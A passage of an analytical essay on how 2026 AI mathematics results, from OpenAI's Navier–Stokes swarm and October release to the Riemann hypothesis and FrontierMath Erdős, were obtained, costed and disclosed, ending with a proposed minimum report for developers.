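The zeta-function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. The function's nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. The 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had ruled them out only in a thin region that narrows farther up the strip.

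TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for the result. Leech and colleagues reasonably infer from OpenAI's remark about the procedure that the result needed far more than three hours of Pro computation.

A single 500-hour run would add 1.3 hours to the average over the release's 372 results. If OpenAI included the zeta-function result in its average, the typical result may have needed noticeably less than three hours.

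Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more results. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that they include a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. This time OpenAI handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete. People may therefore do much of the work on a published paper even when they did none of the search.

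### Sutherland's objection

Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that using a single agent "would be a striking difference" from the Navier–Stokes swarm. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected in Scientific American that claims about a single agent remain unverified until people outside the company can repeat the work.

His objection is about how OpenAI found the proofs, which a Lean check cannot reveal. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for ten of the proofs. They object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts written afterwards. Such a summary could leave out a failed run without containing anything false.

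An outsider would need the model, the harness and the prompt to repeat the work. OpenAI had not released the model by October, although it said it was working to do so. A later test on a released version would also have to ensure that the model had not been trained on the published proofs and could not find them online.

An outside test of earlier results suggests what such a repetition might look like. In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical advances by GPT‑6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge then gave the problems to Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic sells to the public. Claude Fable worked on its own, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours.

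This makes it more believable that a single agent can solve research problems of that kind. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's claims, because the test used a different model. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, and the report doesn't give the number of attempts per problem. The test did not cover the October results, so Sutherland's objection still applies to them.

OpenAI's cost figure for August, about $2,000, covers only the tokens in the successful solutions, priced at the rates of one of its cheaper models. It too leaves out failed attempts.

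### The swarm and three hours of Pro

The Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 agent-hours, and an average October result took three hours with Pro. The ratio of these figures, about 293,000, is not a reliable measure of relative computation, because Pro may follow several lines of reasoning at once. Tokens allow a somewhat better comparison, although the October figures are still very rough.

| | Navier–Stokes | Average October result | How many times larger |
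| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported time | At most 880,000 agent-hours | Equivalent of about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | Not comparable |
| Tokens | About 130 billion (output only) | 1 to 20 million, estimated by Leech and colleagues | 6,500 to 130,000 |
| Price | About $6.5 million at GPT‑6 Astra's public price | $100 to $1,000, estimated by Leech and colleagues | 6,500 to 65,000 |

Comparing the hours is misleading because Pro may write much faster than a single agent in the swarm. Each agent wrote at least 41 tokens per second on average, assuming that all of them ran for the full 88 hours. If Pro wrote 20 million tokens in three hours, its rate was about 1,850 per second, which is hard to explain unless it runs many lines of reasoning in parallel. If it wrote one million, its rate was only 93 per second, which a single line of reasoning could plausibly reach.

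The swarm's agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote 13 million tokens each on average, which is within the range estimated for a whole October result. So the swarm used roughly as many tokens as 10,000 typical October runs, though this estimate could be off by a large factor. It is unknown whether 10,000 separate runs on Navier–Stokes would also have found a proof. OpenAI didn't report trying this, and it said the group that succeeded used the Euler solution and other groups' findings.

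#### Was it the same model?

OpenAI attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" and links those words to its Navier–Stokes announcement. This suggests that the same model, or at least the same line of development, produced both. But the model was still in training in September, and OpenAI had already replaced it once with a further trained version during the Navier–Stokes run, so it could have changed again by October.

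If the two versions were nearly the same, the October release would show that the model in the swarm could solve many open problems without a swarm. The swarm would then have been a way to solve an especially hard problem. If a month of extra training had made the model much better, that improvement would account for some of the reduction in computation. A modest gain on each step of a proof can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, as in Epoch AI's ten-step example.

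In either case, comparing the two announcements doesn't test one agent against 10,000, because the problems were selected differently. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes before anyone at the company knew whether the model could solve it, although it put more resources into the problem once the Euler result looked promising. The 372 published problems are the ones the model succeeded on, out of about 4,000. They are likely to be easier for the model than the average problem on the list, and probably much easier than Navier–Stokes. The difference in computation therefore reflects the method, the model and the choice of problems, and these effects can't be separated using the published figures.

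The zeta-function result, one of the hardest in the release, was the only one that required something other than the standard procedure. This is a reason to doubt that swarms had become unnecessary by October.

### First Proof

The terms "swarm" and "one agent" both leave out what people contribute during the work. The clearest example is OpenAI's entry for First Proof in February 2026. The challenge had ten research problems whose authors had unpublished proofs, so a model could not copy an answer.

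OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a project that began over a weekend with a model still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10. Later versions solved at least three more, by the company's estimate, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still considered its proofs for five of the ten problems likely to be correct.

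People chose among attempts, suggested strategies to retry and asked for clearer proofs. They also passed text between the new model and ChatGPT, which helped with checking, formatting and style. An attempt that retries a suggested strategy uses some of what people learned from the earlier one. Because the model was also changing, a pass@k calculated from the attempts would have no clear meaning.

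The Stack reports that the rules did not allow people to assist the models, and that OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear records of their exchanges. OpenAI later described a technique meant to produce similar results without human intervention, but had tested it on only one of the proofs. The company acknowledged that the process had been a "fast sprint" and less clean than a proper evaluation would require. Its entry is decent evidence that people working with the model could produce several research-level proofs within days, but it doesn't show how many of them the model would have found alone.

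### The Riemann hypothesis

The October result had left three-quarters of the strip open. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports the announcement.

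Neither label from the OpenAI announcements fits this result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert who steers a model away from hopeless strategies can save it a great deal of searching, even if the model writes every line of the proof. But Alpöge's remark suggests that the model did more than carry out his plan, at least towards the end.

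It is hard to tell from the finished proof how much credit the person and the model each deserve. A record of their conversation would show who first proposed each main idea, but even that might not be enough, because a person can contribute a great deal by recognising which of the model's suggestions is worth pursuing.

It is much clearer that the result is correct than how it was obtained. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. The shorter version gives mathematicians a far better chance of understanding the argument.

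### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially fewer parts of the input than an ordinary computer needs to read.

The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. "Research system" could mean one agent in a well-designed harness or a large team of agents. Over three days, one agent could work for at most 72 agent-hours and a thousand agents for at most 72,000, so the length of the run is a poor measure of the computation used.

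The company's own work on the system is also part of the explanation. The people who design a harness can influence the result without saying anything about the problem during the run, so a run can accurately be described as "without human help" even though much human work made it possible.

Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. Experts had only just begun going through the October release when OpenAI published it.

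### The results compared

The table puts these cases side by side. A dash means that there is no specific figure or description to give.

| Result | Method | Attempts | Human input | Cost | Verification | Still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Swarm of up to 10,000 agents in the successful group | Several groups and several rounds of prompts | Staff chose the problem, moved agents to it and passed findings between groups | About 130 billion output tokens; "millions of dollars" | Lean | Whether separate agents or a smaller team would have succeeded |
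| October release, standard procedure | One agent and one prompt for almost all results, according to OpenAI | About 4,000 problems; attempts at each unclear | Staff supplied the problems and prompts | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average | Lean for about 42% of manuscripts; three withdrawn | Attempts per problem, and whether outsiders can repeat the results |
| Zeta-function result (October) | Outside the standard procedure | – | – | Probably far more than 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | Lean, with the check repeated by an outsider | What the procedure was |
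| First Proof (February) | Changing versions of one model, with retries | A few for some problems | Staff suggested strategies, passed on expert comments and chose among attempts | – | Expert review; five of ten proofs considered likely correct | What the model would have solved alone |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A mathematician working with Claude | – | Alpöge guided the approach until near the end | – | Lean, with several independent checks | How the main ideas divide between Alpöge and Claude |
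| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (November) | A company's research system running an Anthropic model | Proof found on the third day of a run | The company built the system | – | Lean and human experts | How many agents and runs the company used |

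## Controlled tests and what developers disclose

Many questions about the 2026 results remain open because the developers left out basic facts about how they got them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, raised this problem before the autumn announcements, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, puts the claim about AI's abilities in the form of a template: at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, *some* tools can do *some* research tasks with *some* success rate. People who seem to disagree about AI may only be filling in each "some" differently.

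Tao names four shortcomings in the public evidence:

- Developers announce successes but not failures.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computation used.
- The amount of human guidance is unclear.
- It is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth: nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so we can't tell which models are better or when models first became able to solve such problems.

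Leaving out unsolved problems, or failed attempts at the problems a developer did solve, can distort a best-of-N result. A large swarm is too expensive to run many times, so unreported repeat runs are less likely. Failures on other problems still matter, as when OpenAI's agents worked on several Millennium problems and solved one.

The important measure of computation also differs between the two methods. For best-of-N sampling, it is the number of attempts, which gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A swarm may make only one attempt, so the number of agents and the total tokens are more informative.

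Human guidance is harder to trace in a swarm than in best-of-N sampling, where people can influence the result mainly through the prompt and the final choice. While a swarm is running, people can also reassign agents, pass on findings and drop whole lines of work.

With both methods, it can be hard to tell whether a solution is new. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT‑5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT‑5 had actually found solutions that were already in the literature. Less clear-cut cases are common, since a new proof may combine known techniques in a way that takes experts months to assess.

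These gaps don't always occur together. In February, OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems, so the number attempted was clear, but its staff kept poor records of the help they gave.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult. A human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

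A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checks the result. The agent has a command line, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. It can also start sub-agents, so one attempt may involve several agents. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither the sub-agents nor the papers had improved accuracy over a basic agent on an earlier set of open conjectures.

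Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance.

| Model | Conjectures solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

GPT‑6 Astra disproved Problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, for $218. It proved Problem 126 for $247, showing that the number of different primes that must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers grows faster than any multiple of log n.

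GPT‑6 Astra had no public price during the test, so the harness used GPT‑5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts therefore cost about $550 instead of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true price. This excluded a third solution, to Problem 1, which had cost $405.

The score is imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 2 out of 68 is about 0.4% to 10%, and two models of equal ability could easily score 2 and 0. Repeated attempts give better evidence that GPT‑6 Astra was ahead. It made eight further attempts at the two problems, some with a different setup, and succeeded every time for less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once, and all eight of their attempts failed.

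### What more attempts found

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT‑6 Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different agent setups. It solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT‑6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

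Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300. Longer attempts may therefore have helped more than extra ones, and best-of-N sampling limited to $300 per sample might have solved none of them. This evidence is weak because each problem was attempted only three or four times.

Most of the remaining problems had two to five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. This rules out an average success rate above about 1.7% on those problems. The pattern resembles GPT‑5's 32 runs on the original FrontierMath, where it solved some problems fairly reliably and never solved most of the others.

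According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions thus cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

The repeated successes also show that independent samples can settle the same problem with different arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of Problem 74, and three among the four proofs of Problem 126. The two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same.

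### A low score and famous solutions in the same autumn

Epoch AI published the 3% score on 1 September. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof a week later and released the 372 sets of results in October. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 25% isn't a score for any model, because it combines everyone's efforts with no limit on cost.

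The low score and the later successes are compatible, partly because they come from different models. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training of the Navier–Stokes model began on 28 August, so it was not one of the five models that Epoch AI had tested. In Epoch AI's attempts before September, GPT‑6 Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17 solved conjectures.

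Budgets explain much of the difference for Navier–Stokes but little of it for the October release. At public prices, the Navier–Stokes effort cost about 21,000 times as much as one benchmark attempt. An average October result used perhaps $100 to $1,000 of computation, a range that includes the benchmark's $300.

The benchmark also requires a Lean proof within the same $300, whereas OpenAI could find a proof and formalize it later, or not at all. Formalizing can be the larger job. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI reports that the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still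 score zero on it.

The choice of problems can change a score greatly. The second round of First Proof again used ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is 70% against 3% at broadly similar prices, with models that were public by late May. Some of the gap comes from combining the results of four systems and accepting ordinary written proofs. But much of it probably comes from the problems, since First Proof's all had short proofs that someone had already found.

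Even a 3% success rate on the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried would have produced about 120 solutions.

### Whether a fixed budget is fair to a swarm

A defender of swarms could object that a $300 limit rules them out. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes effort wrote about 13 million output tokens, but at GPT‑6 Astra's public price, $300 pays for at most 6 million. Split among 10,000 agents, that would be 600 tokens each, barely enough to describe an approach. The fixed harness has a similar effect, because it was built for one lead agent and its helpers, not for groups that work separately for days and then exchange findings.

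This objection is right about what the score measures. The evidence on team size also partly supports it, since in experiments by Wang and colleagues the advantage of parallel teams over independent agents grew with the budget. A benchmark with a small budget could therefore favour the method that would lose with a large one. Adamczewski and Bloom don't claim to have found the most that AI can do, and they call for tests that vary the budget systematically.

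Without the limit, the scores would be impossible to compare. Suppose one system solves 5% of the problems at $300 per problem and another solves 15% at $30,000 per problem. The second might be the better system, or it might be the first one run 100 times. A fixed harness likewise keeps readers from mistaking a developer's skill at building harnesses for a better model.

A better test would set a large fixed budget without prescribing how the agents are organised. With $30,000 per problem, one group of testers could run 100 separate attempts at $300 each, while another could spend the whole amount on a single team of agents. Both would use the same model, tools and checker. On all 68 problems, each method would cost about $2 million, less than a third of the estimated price of the Navier–Stokes run. Testing at $300, $3,000 and $30,000 per problem would also show whether the better method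 changes as the budget grows.

Even that test would reveal little about a run costing millions of dollars. Spending the Navier–Stokes budget on each of the 68 problems would take about $440 million, so the developers' own records will probably remain the main evidence about the largest swarms.

### Ten solutions from how many problems?

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science by an early version of GPT‑6 Astra. It said the main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

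A month later, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a remark from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems. The remark attributed this to "word on the math streets of SF", so it is hearsay, and OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed or denied it.

If OpenAI tried the model once on each of the ten problems it solved, and on no others, its success rate on such problems is probably above 74%. If OpenAI tried it once on each of 500 problems, the rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. A mathematician with one similar problem could expect the model to solve it in the first case, but it would almost certainly fail in the second.

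The cost changes just as much. Willison read OpenAI's figure of about $2,000 as the cost of each solution, but the wording thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean the total for all ten, or about $200 each. The table assumes that failed problems cost as much as solved ones.

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Cost per solution at $2,000 per problem | Cost per solution at $200 per problem |
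| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 500 (hearsay) | 2% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The rumoured rate is plausible because it is close to the 3% that Epoch AI measured for a pre-release version of the same model, but the two lists of problems are different, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Even a 2% success rate would be remarkable for problems on which specialists had made no progress for ten years.

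A claim is much easier to interpret when developers publish their failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported solving nine of 353 Erdős problems, so readers can work out the success rate. Because they named the nine, others could check what counted as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine Lean statements came from seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

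### The guidelines of 29 September

In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to AGMAI, its nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

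AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its guidelines, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before OpenAI's October release. OpenAI said it had drawn on them.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
| --- | --- |
| Name the model | Called an "internal frontier model" in the announcement |
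| Publish the prompts for each result | Done for ten results |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Done for ten results |
| State the time and estimated cost for each result | An average for the release, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, so the failures can be counted, though not how comparable they were |
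| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for about 42% of manuscripts, with more promised |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks for alternatives |
| Fund work to help people understand the results | Workshops, conferences and special programs promised |
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined |

The release met the recommendation on failures better than it met most of the others, which matters because the number of problems attempted is one of the hardest facts for outsiders to find out. A week was also too short for some of the work, such as formalizing hundreds of papers. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for leaving out the prompts, times and costs, which a harness can record automatically. If nearly all the results came from one standard procedure, the prompts should have been especially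 easy to publish.

OpenAI openly rejected the request to stop testing on closed models. TechSpot reports that the company argued such tests help it develop scientific tools faster. Without access to the model, outsiders have to rely on its records, so the missing details matter more.

Even if OpenAI had fully complied with the guidelines, its report would not have shown which method it used. A company that spent $15,000 running an agent 50 times at $300 each and published only the successful run could report the same details as one that succeeded on its first attempt. The guidelines don't cover the number of attempts or specify whether the reported cost should include failed ones.

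### A minimum report

Six pieces of information would let a reader tell the methods apart. Each prevents a specific confusion.

| Information | What the developer should state | What a reader might otherwise confuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per problem | Every complete run, including failures and restarts | A single run and best-of-N sampling |
| Problems attempted | The full list, how staff chose it and when they fixed it | A reliable model and a few lucky successes |
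| Communication | The number of agents, and what they could read of one another's work | Separate samples and a multi-agent pipeline |
| Verifier | What checked the work, when, and who or what chose the final proof | A model that finds a proof and a person who recognises one |
| Human input | All prompts, hints and decisions made during the work | The model's ideas and the staff's |
| Total cost | Tokens and dollars for all attempts, including failed problems | The price of a success and the price of finding one |

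Some of these disclosures need more detail than they first appear to. Communication can pass through a person, as when OpenAI's staff carried findings from one Navier–Stokes group to another, so developers should report where each prompt's contents came from. They should also list attempts problem by problem, because an average can mislead. If a developer made one attempt at each of 99 problems and 901 at the last, the average is ten, although no problem received close to ten attempts.

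The developer should also count successful and failed attempts in the same way. Adamczewski and Bloom disclosed that they left out attempts that ended because of infrastructure failures. This is reasonable if a machine crashed, but a developer could also dismiss an unpromising run as a technical failure.

A complete report can be short, roughly like this one for GPT‑6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős. The model made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, which Bloom had chosen in advance, and solved two. A lead agent could start sub-agents, Lean was available throughout and Comparator at the end, and no human gave guidance during the run. The counted cost was up to $300 per conjecture, or up to about $20,000 in all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) is similarly brief about a test on other open problems, with four runs per problem and one million output tokens per run.

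Most of this information is already in a developer's logs and computing bills. Human input is the exception, because staff may give a hint in one chat window and choose between drafts in another. A developer would therefore need to start recording these hints and choices before the first attempt.
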